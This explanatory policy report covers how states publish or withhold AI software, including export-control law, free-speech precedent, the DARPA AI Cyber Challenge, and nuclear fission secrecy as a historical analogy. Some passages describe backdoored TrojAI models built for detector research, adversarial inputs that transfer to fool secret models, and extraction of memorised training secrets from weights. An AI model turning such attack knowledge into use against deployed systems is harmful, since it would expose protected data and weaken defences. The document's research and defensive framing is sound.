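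The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review pointed out that one of the regulations cited in it concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered all foreign nationals.

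Whether export law allowed the order depends on what the government thought Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case of controlled technology, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **The answers.** An answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might count as information needed to develop a controlled item. The letter, however, named the models themselves and no particular kind of answer.
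- **Remote use.** This fits the order best and the law worst. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members saw a gap.

Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its reply as a release of the model. The Commerce Department could answer that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of replies, a technique called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can partly reconstruct the source from it. The Review's objection is persuasive for use inside the United States. Its suggestion that Anthropic could also have invoked the exemption for published software looks weaker, since customers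 could query the models but not download them.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). These were reportedly around 100 US organisations. On 30 June, a week after a software company sued over the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a report that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

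The episode is good evidence that the government can shut off a private model within hours, but it does little to establish that doing so is lawful. It came ten days after President Trump signed an order on AI and security. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes the order's statement that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That statement applies only to the order itself, and the Commerce Department relied on older powers. The government also did not always need a legal order. Gold reports that the White House asked another company, OpenAI, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, and Báo Hà Tĩnh, a Vietnamese newspaper relaying agency reports, says that OpenAI complied.

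### What free-speech law allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but it gives officials no general right to publish government secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former intelligence officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. An engineer who writes classified code for the air force and signs a similar agreement is bound in much the same way.

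Outsiders have far more protection. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, the government's own classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Lawyers now commonly treat his phrase as the test for whether a prior restraint is allowed.

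In *United States v. Progressive*, a judge found that the government had met this standard. In March 1979 the government sued The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public material and interviews. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order and then a preliminary injunction against publication. He thought the article might help a country get the bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide.

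The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter by another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government abandoned the case, the courts dismissed it, and the magazine published the article. The injunction had lasted about six months. No appeals court decided whether the injunction was lawful or whether the "born secret" rule can bind a private citizen. Judge Warren's decision does not bind other courts.

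*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* tested whether the government could require a licence to publish code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. A district judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one.

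In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and the case went back to the district court. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but the judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the disputed parts against him. *Bernstein* left no appeals-court precedent, though people often cite it as the case that established code as speech.

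In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but told courts to consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit said that code can be both expressive and functional, and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Courts therefore treat a restriction on code more leniently if it targets what the program does rather than the ideas in it.

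### Proposals to classify AI research

Some researchers want secrecy law to cover AI research by subject, as the Atomic Energy Act covers bomb design. Mark and Scher discuss a scheme in which agencies could classify specified kinds of AI research, even when private laboratories carry it out, and penalize publication. They cite the risks that dangerous methods could spread to terrorists or rival states and that advanced AI might escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which countries would ban both conducting and publishing research that advances towards AI far smarter than people or makes the treaty harder to verify. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question how government could help companies protect secret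 algorithms.

All three works have at least one author from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards human extinction as a likely result of current AI development. They are evidence that the idea has serious advocates, but not that it has wide support.

The government can classify code it owns without a new law, because Executive Order 13526 already covers it. Agencies can write classification guides that list the kinds of information staff should mark. The order applies to private research only if the government controls the information, so Congress would have to pass a statute to make other private research secret. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing such research as a prior restraint. The government would then have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which they think would require hard evidence. In the *Progressive* case,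 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but in June 2026 the government and Anthropic could not agree on whether one jailbreak was dangerous. A judge would have to resolve that sort of dispute before approving a ban.

The AI research to be kept secret is also harder to define in law than bomb design, which has few civilian uses and so can be described fairly narrowly. A rule against publishing methods that make AI models more capable would cover a large share of ordinary papers in the field, including those on the general methods behind the vehicle recogniser. A narrower rule, for example against methods that mainly help a model write cyberweapons, would have a better chance in court but would not cover the general advances that worry its supporters most.

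Mark and Scher think that the government could restrict weights more easily than algorithms. People write training code partly to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*, but the panel expressly left open whether object code is protected, and the court later withdrew the opinion. The distinction between weights and algorithms is sensible, but Mark and Scher are predicting how judges will rule.

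They also think that a licensing scheme for releasing models would survive more easily than a ban on publishing research if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and required the government to justify refusals. The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern and set no public standard for lifting the restriction, so it would be a poor model for such a scheme.

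The government could avoid most of these problems by doing the research itself. Barnett and Scher describe a possible national project in which the United States races to build advanced AI under government control. Results produced by or for the project would meet the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526, and officials could classify them if they met the order's other three conditions. Its scientists would have no more right to publish than the engineers who work on the air force's secret code. Outsiders who found the same methods independently could still publish them, unless Congress passed a law like the Atomic Energy Act and the courts upheld it.

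## Which AI software have states published, and which have they withheld?

States have published AI systems that find and repair security flaws, tools for testing models, and several large language models. The AI software they are known to have withheld flies combat aircraft, helps pick targets, or was trained on intelligence material. The table compares cases that the developers themselves have described publicly. One of them, the National Security Agency's Ghidra, is not AI but is a rare example of a secret program that an intelligence agency later published in full.

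| Body | Software | Released | Kept back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Seven systems from its AI Cyber Challenge, which find and repair flaws in programs | Source code of all seven, plus contest infrastructure | Some contest data, at least until early 2026 | To get the technology to defenders quickly |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Ghidra, which helps analysts work out what a compiled program does | Full source code and build instructions | Unknown | To help defenders and attract outside contributions |
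| The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) | JATIC, a set of tools for testing models | Some of the tools | The military models and data that the tools test | To let teams without their own infrastructure start testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Inspect, a framework for testing language models | The whole framework | Some of the tests the institute runs | To give developers and governments a shared way of testing |
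| Swiss federal institutes of technology and national supercomputing centre | Apertus, a language model | Weights, training code, data methods and intermediate versions | Little of substance | To offer a transparent model that others can check and build on |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Falcon 40B, a language model | Weights and a sample of the training text | Most of the training text | To give researchers and firms wide access |

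### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023. Teams had two years to build systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. The targets were open-source programs, which hospitals, banks and utilities depend on and volunteers often maintain.

At the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers planted flaws in copies of five real programs, including the Linux kernel. Each system had four hours and $100 per task. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and that one found a flaw in the database program SQLite that nobody had planted. The top seven teams each won $2 million and a place in the final.

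The final, in the summer of 2025, ran for about 143 hours, and nobody could touch the systems once it had begun. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the design in detail. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models. Some of the 53 tasks required a search of a whole program and others concerned only a recent change to one. A system could score in four ways:

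- Proof, up to 2 points. It supplies an input that makes the program crash or misbehave.
- Patch, up to 6 points. It removes the flaw and leaves the program working.
- Warning check, up to 1 point. It judges whether another tool's warning about a flaw is correct.
- Bundle, up to 7 points. It links the proof, patch and warning that concern the same flaw, and loses points if it links them wrongly.

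Proofs, patches and warning checks lost up to half their value as time passed, and a team that submitted too much wrong work lost part of its score. A team that could only find flaws had little chance of winning, because a patch was worth three times as many points as a proof. The organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on old ones but wrote them anew, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training.

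### What the systems found, and at what cost

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, which is why older accounts give success rates of 77% and 61% instead of 86% and 68%. (DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of those planted. The teams patched 80% of what they found.)

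These rates overstate what any single system achieved. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to 219.4 for Trail of Bits, largely because its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom competed, also tried simpler methods on the same 63 flaws. Fuzzing, which feeds a program varied inputs until something breaks, found 34 of them under laboratory conditions. The contest systems found 22 that fuzzing had missed, and the researchers attribute most of that gain to language models. Patches were less dependable. About 84% of Team Atlanta's were correct, against 32% for third-placed Theori and 23% for a team called FuzzingBrain, so a person still needs to check them.

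The number of real flaws varies by source and date. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25, with 12 patched. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers who later checked the results reproduced 27 issues, but some turned out not to matter for security. The maintainers of one program, for instance, expect certain documents to cause errors and do not treat those errors as flaws.

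DARPA's headline cost was about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost per success, counting each proof, patch, warning check and bundle as one success, and reports total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models. At $152 each, that would have bought about 2,360 successes, more than the seven teams could have earned by proving, patching and bundling every planted flaw once. The $152 figure must therefore include repeated successes or exclude some of the spending.

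Dividing the full $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. That is a harsh measure, because several teams often patched the same flaw and the money also paid for the other tasks. Neither figure includes the developers' two years of work or the prizes of about $29.5 million.

### Why DARPA published tools that attackers could use

DARPA required teams to agree to release their systems under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative in order to compete in the final and accept the prize money. This meant DARPA did not need to own the software or negotiate the right to publish it, which is the usual difficulty with contractors' code. Four teams released their systems on the day of the results, and all seven had done so by late September 2025, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025).

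A system that finds flaws and proves they are real could help an attacker. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, dismissed this worry in SIGNAL Media's *AI Cyber Challenge Prepares for Final Battle*. He cited a study of nearly 1,000 flaws, of which the most active ransomware gangs had exploited only four. He argued that attackers already have more flaws than they use, while defenders lack the labour to analyse and repair their software. A tool that does both should therefore help defenders more.

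The argument is reasonable for ransomware gangs, which can make a living from a few reliable flaws. It is weaker for a foreign intelligence service that wants to enter one network and may need a flaw nobody else knows. It also assumes that defenders install the repairs. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, says in CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* that patching a flaw takes 491 days on average in health care, against 60 to 90 in most other industries. An attacker who ran the same tool on a hospital's software could have more than a year to exploit the flaws it found.

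Two features of the release reduce the added danger. A proof only makes a program misbehave, and turning that into a break-in usually takes further work. The teams' code also relies heavily on commercial language models. An attacker would have to pay for these, and the provider could cut off the attacker's access, though a skilled attacker could substitute a downloadable model.

DARPA could have given the systems only to approved maintainers, but vetting would have been slow because open-source maintainers number in the thousands and many work alone.

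### What happened to the code

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven published code bases more than half a year after the final and called them "largely unusable" outside the original teams. Each team had built its own infrastructure for running its system and tied it to the contest's cloud service, which no longer existed. The parts of each system also depended on each other so heavily that nobody could combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.

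That verdict is somewhat too harsh. The same study lists three systems with versions that run on a single machine and a fourth with instructions for running it on one, and in the August 2026 conference version Chin and colleagues wrote "the majority" instead of "all seven". They were also promoting a remedy, a common framework called OSS-CRS. But when they moved the winning system to it, they found ten unknown flaws in eight projects, which suggests that the methods were sound and the packaging was the problem. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts the framework.

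DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 they had paid out $830,000, and the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Infrastructure companies have been slower to take part. Theori, which now sells its system, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them.

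Woeste lists other discoveries, including 62 flaws that FuzzingBrain's developers found in 26 projects, one of which was Ghidra. But the original teams made nearly all the reported discoveries, and they would have had their own code even if DARPA had kept it from everyone else. The discoveries are therefore good evidence for paying skilled teams to hunt for flaws, but weaker evidence for publishing the tools. The clearest gain from publication so far is that researchers could compare seven systems, learn why they were hard to reuse and build something better.

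### Ghidra and the tools for testing models

Ghidra serves a similar purpose to the DARPA systems but leaves the reasoning to people. It converts a compiled program, such as a piece of malware, into a form that an analyst can read. The tool was once classified, and military analysts and contractors used it in sensitive but unclassified work before its public release, according to CyberScoop's *NSA puts 'Ghidra,' its reverse-engineering tool for malware*. NSA announced the release in March 2019 and published the full source code on 4 April, according to its *Attention Ghidra Users* (2019). Four years later, NSA said it had adopted improvements written by members of the public. Outsiders cannot tell how closely the public version matches the internal one.

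The Pentagon has published software for testing AI models. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists tools that look for mislabelled training pictures, split data fairly into training and test sets, and produce standard reports. IBM and the JATIC programme made another tool, which measures how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to fool it. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes the tool's code as open source. DARPA's GARD programme worked on the same problem. ExecutiveGov reports that it used a public set of pictures containing printed patches designed to confuse image-recognition software.

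Tools like these matter because an auditor has to test a model to learn how it behaves, including when someone tries to fool it. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), an input built to fool one model often fools others that do the same job. An enemy could therefore practise fooling a public vehicle recogniser and then have some success fooling the air force's secret one.

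IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, published thousands of small models through TrojAI, its programme on models that someone has secretly sabotaged during training. Some of the published models were sabotaged so that researchers could develop detectors, and IARPA withheld other models to score the detectors they submitted. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect in May 2024. Anyone can download the framework, but the institute keeps some of its own test methods confidential, partly so that developers can't prepare their models for them.

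The nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos has published URSA, a research agent that uses a language model to plan studies, search the literature, and write and run code. The AI memorandum did not require this, so the laboratory evidently saw some advantage in publishing. URSA is general-purpose software, and publishing it doesn't reveal the weapons programs that a laboratory might connect it to.

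### National language models

Apertus is probably the most complete release of a large model by public institutions. The Swiss developers published versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in September 2025, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. They used only public data, so they had no secret sources to protect.

Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released less of Falcon. It published the weights of Falcon 40B in May 2023 and dropped a demand for royalties from commercial users within days. The licence for the larger Falcon 180B restricts companies from offering the model as a hosted service, so that version is open-weight but not open-source.

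Israel has published some of its language technology and withheld some. Its defence research directorate funds a national programme for processing Hebrew and Arabic, which has published datasets and sponsored a public leaderboard for Hebrew language models. In March 2025 the Guardian, with two Israeli outlets, reported that the army's Unit 8200 had built a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations. The army has not published that model, and what is known about it comes from journalists and their sources.

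In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both government-backed, publish model weights for download. The Shanghai laboratory also publishes OpenCompass, a widely used testing kit. These releases are poor evidence of what the Chinese army does with its own software.

### Air combat and targeting

DARPA has publicised its Air Combat Evolution programme but has not published the software that flew the programme's AI-controlled F-16. In 2020 it livestreamed a simulated dogfight in which a company's AI beat a human F-16 pilot by five rounds to none. Lockheed Martin, whose entry came second among the AI teams, later published a paper on its method. By September 2023 the programme had moved to real aircraft, and an AI-controlled F-16 flew mock combat against one with a human pilot. DARPA announced those flights in April 2024 and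 released video, but officials would not say which side had won.

The Pentagon's Maven programme is the closest real counterpart to the vehicle recogniser, since it began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. Its trained models and operational settings are not public, though a few test results have come out through the press. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Outsiders cannot check those figures or learn how Maven handles anything else.

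### Models trained on classified data

According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays MIT Technology Review, officials are planning secure data centres where companies such as OpenAI or xAI could train military versions of their large language models on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The training would put classified information into the models' weights, whereas until now models could only read classified documents to answer questions. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with security clearance. Officials intend to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The account rests on one unnamed official and describes a plan, so it is weak evidence of what the Pentagon has done since.

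Weights trained on secrets can reveal those secrets, because training adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the text the model is shown. A model learns a common fact from thousands of documents, each of which has little effect on the weights. But an agent's name and meeting place may appear together in only one report, and the model can end up storing that passage almost word for word.

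Suppose somebody types the opening of the report, and the model gives each of the next 20 words a probability of 95%. It will reproduce the whole passage about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A model not trained on the report might give each correct word a probability of 10%, and would practically never produce all 20.

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names and contact details. Carlini and others later found that larger models memorise more, and that models are much more likely to repeat text that appeared many times in their training data. Analysts often copy passages from one intelligence report into the next, so a model trained on classified archives may be especially prone to repeating them.

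An enemy who already has a document can use a different attack to check whether the model was trained on it. He compares the probability the model assigns to the text with the probability assigned by a similar model that wasn't trained on it. An unusually high probability suggests that the document was in the training data, and so that the other side has a copy. This works poorly on large models trained on each document only once. Both attacks are easier for someone who has the weights, because he can read exact probabilities and try as often as he likes.

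Developers can lower the risk by deleting duplicates from the training data. The makers of Apertus also left some words out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, to make the model less likely to learn long passages in full. Neither measure eliminates the risk, and nobody can reliably remove one fact from a set of weights the way a security officer can black out one line of a report before releasing it. The same difficulty arises inside government, where a model trained on several programmes' secrets might reveal one programme's sources to an analyst cleared only for another.

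### The Genesis Mission

The US government will have to manage the same mixture of open and secret data in its largest plan for scientific AI. President Trump's order of November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, directs the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of computers, datasets and AI models for research. The platform draws on the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons.

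The order provides for sharing mainly through partnerships. The department is to work with companies and universities under standard agreements, with clear policies on ownership and licensing of the results and protection of trade secrets. Outside partners who use the platform's data and models must comply with classification, privacy and export-control rules. The order creates no general duty to publish code or weights, so "sharing" under it will often mean limited access. Contractors run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, so the AI memorandum does not cover those 16 either. How much of the mission's software becomes public will therefore depend largely on the department and the laboratories.

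### Do states publish test tools more readily than weights?

The American and British security bodies discussed here have published frameworks, test tools and the code of flaw-finding systems, but none appears to have published the weights, training data or settings of a model in military use. This makes sense because a test tool contains nothing secret until someone loads a model and data into it, and it becomes more useful when many laboratories use it and can compare results.

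The pattern does not hold for all states or all software. Switzerland, Abu Dhabi and the Chinese laboratories published their models' weights because they wanted people to adopt the models and had trained them largely on public text. DARPA published systems with obvious offensive uses. Some test material also stays private, since a published question may end up in the next model's training data, and a good question about biological weapons may be dangerous. The data a program learned from and the job it does seem to explain these decisions better than whether it is a tool or a model.

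Even this conclusion rests on a skewed sample. Agencies announce what they publish, but the public learns of withheld programs only through leaks, budget papers or agencies that want to advertise them. Outsiders cannot count secret projects, so they cannot calculate what share of each kind of software a state releases. Suppose a state has published eight test tools and the weights of two models. If it has built ten test tools and 200 models, it has released 80% of the tools and 1% of the models. The public record would look the same if it had built 800 test tools and four models, and so released 1% of the tools and half of the models. The exemption reports that Congress receives under the SHARE IT Act could supply part of the missing total, but the public will not see any classified annex.

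## What does the secrecy over nuclear fission show?

It is hard to judge what a state has gained from secrecy while the secrets last. Nuclear fission is an unusually good case because historians can now read the letters of the physicists who withheld results from 1939 onwards and compare them with what German and Soviet scientists knew at the time. Writers on AI policy also cite it often, both for and against openness.

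Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus, usually after a neutron hits it. If each split releases enough new neutrons to cause at least one more, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction, which can supply the energy for a power station or a bomb. German chemists discovered fission in uranium in December 1938 and published almost at once.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot-Curie's refusal

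Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought his reaction would not work. They were right about the mechanisms he had in mind, which did not involve fission because nobody yet knew of it.

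In January 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning him that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay them because most of the group wanted to. At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so that the submission date would prove who had been first, but journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent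 British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he doubted that everyone would obey an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees without much standing. His team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. He also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany. A press release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the same result, so the secret seemed to be out.

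On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number made a chain reaction look possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research in both countries.

Secrecy could have hidden the number of neutrons each fission releases, but probably not the idea of a chain reaction. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of fission becoming public. Measuring the neutrons was harder. The French group believed that laboratories everywhere were trying, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. If both groups had kept their results secret, they might have gained some months.

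### The American review committee of 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of the committee's meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

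Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own on reactor design. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a letter explaining how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also split. That element, plutonium, was later used in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. But in June two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published their discovery of neptunium, the step before plutonium. They had not seen the connection with bombs, which Turner explained in his unpublished letter.

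Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, then wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission. His reviewers circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones, and let only a small circle read the rest. Breit promised authors that he would eventually publish their papers with the original dates. Some papers did appear this way. Glenn Seaborg's team sent the *Physical Review* two letters on the discovery of plutonium, which remained unpublished until after the war, according to Inference, a science review.

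Breit's system covered American fission research within weeks, without any government order. It helped that nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office and that Germany was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

### What the withheld graphite result cost Germany

Most early reactors needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Graphite was cheap and plentiful, but would work only if it absorbed almost no neutrons. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that it absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, took Szilard's side.

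German physicists measured graphite later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, perhaps because their samples were impure. They relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

There is good reason to doubt this. Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the Germans noticed. The graphite mistake also did not put Germany behind at once. By April 1942 a German experimental reactor was producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. The programme then suffered an accident and lost priority, and many of Germany's best physicists had already emigrated. The graphite error probably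 made a German reactor harder to build, but it is much less likely that it cost Germany a bomb.

In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace reached a similar view of Szilard's campaign. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

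The four main results had quite different histories:

| Result | What its discoverers did | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission, April 1939 | The Paris team published it | British and German physicists alerted their governments |
| Graphite's low absorption, spring 1940 | Columbia withheld it | Germany got it wrong; Soviet physicists got it right and published |
| Route to plutonium, May 1940 | Turner withheld it | Germany had the idea by July 1940; the Soviet Union learned of it from spies in 1943 |
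| Neptunium, June 1940 | The Berkeley team published it | Soviet physicists made no use of it for three years |

Withholding Turner's letter gained about two months against Germany and nearly three years against the Soviet Union. How long a secret lasts depends on who else is working on the problem and whether they think to look for the answer.

### What Flerov read in the silence

Secrecy can itself reveal information. In 1940, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, he looked through American journals for responses to that work. He found nothing on fission, and the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing. That April, he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the Americans were working on a bomb. Ord tells the story without naming Flerov and dates the Soviet inference to 1940.

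Flerov's inference was correct, but it probably mattered less than the story suggests. A Soviet spy in London had sent Moscow a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941, and by early 1942 several sources had reported that the Americans, British and Germans were all working on the problem. His letter would have supported the reports Soviet intelligence already had.

An AI laboratory could reveal secret work in the same way. If an air force team published five papers a year on recognising vehicles and then none, a foreign analyst would want to know why. The team could keep publishing on harmless topics, but a specialist might still notice which subject had disappeared. Ord is unsure whether the United States could realistically have avoided the problem with fission.

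### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an account of its secret atomic bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had commissioned it from the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves knew that his scientists would soon go back to their universities and talk. A public report would show them what they could discuss, and they could be prosecuted if they revealed the secrets it omitted.

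*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* covered the separation of uranium isotopes (forms of the element that differ in weight), the building of reactors and the production of plutonium. It even reported the Columbia measurements showing that carbon absorbed fewer neutrons than physicists had thought, which Pegram had asked Fermi to keep secret. It left out implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates, and some other technical details.

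Officials failed to conceal the importance of reactor poisoning, in which products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The first version contained a sentence on it, which they cut from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the missing sentence that the subject mattered. The same comparison between two versions of a program would take a few seconds in a public repository, which normally keeps every earlier version.

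People disagreed about whether Groves had published too much. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who explains that Groves wanted to protect the most advanced technical details, while his critics thought that even a general outline would save a rival time. Gordin judges that the critics were "more right than wrong". An outline shows which of several expensive routes works. But Soviet spies had already supplied much of the content, so the report mainly confirmed what they had sent. The bomb itself had disclosed perhaps the most valuable fact, that such a weapon was feasible, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima. A state that demonstrates an AI system in public, as DARPA did with its simulated dogfight, also reveals that such a system is feasible, even if it never releases the code.

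The Smyth Report did not settle what people could discuss. That autumn nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of them bound by what they had learned in secret, tried to work out how the bomb functioned and publish the answer. They started from the report and "extrapolated into dangerous territory", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, which also records that the War Department objected. Groves's line could restrain people who knew the secrets, but it also gave capable outsiders a place to begin. The following year Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made a much wider claim over nuclear information.

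### Lessons that writers on AI have drawn

Ord argues that secrecy delays rivals only briefly. British scientists finished their report on the feasibility of a bomb in July 1941, and Moscow had a summary about two months later. By one Soviet estimate, spies eventually delivered 10,000 typed pages. Ord guesses that even if an AI project were as well guarded as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, its key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. The project would then have almost no time to make a powerful system safe before its rivals caught up. He therefore wants safety research done alongside capabilities research.

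Ord's history supports the claim about leaks better than the claim about rivals. The plutonium idea took almost three years to reach Moscow, which is longer than his range allows. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States, although Ord reports that spying is often thought to have saved it one or two years. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American implosion bomb by October 1945, but they still had to find uranium and build plants. If AI rivals would catch up faster, the reason is that software is easier to build from a stolen plan, and the history of the bomb is not evidence for that.

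In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) worry more about what secrecy does to the state that practises it. Groves kept information in separate compartments. In 1944 and 1945, Szilard and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant believed the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly soon. Groves disagreed, and secrecy rules prevented an open debate. The public trusted Groves because he knew the most secrets, but the scientists' forecasts proved more accurate.

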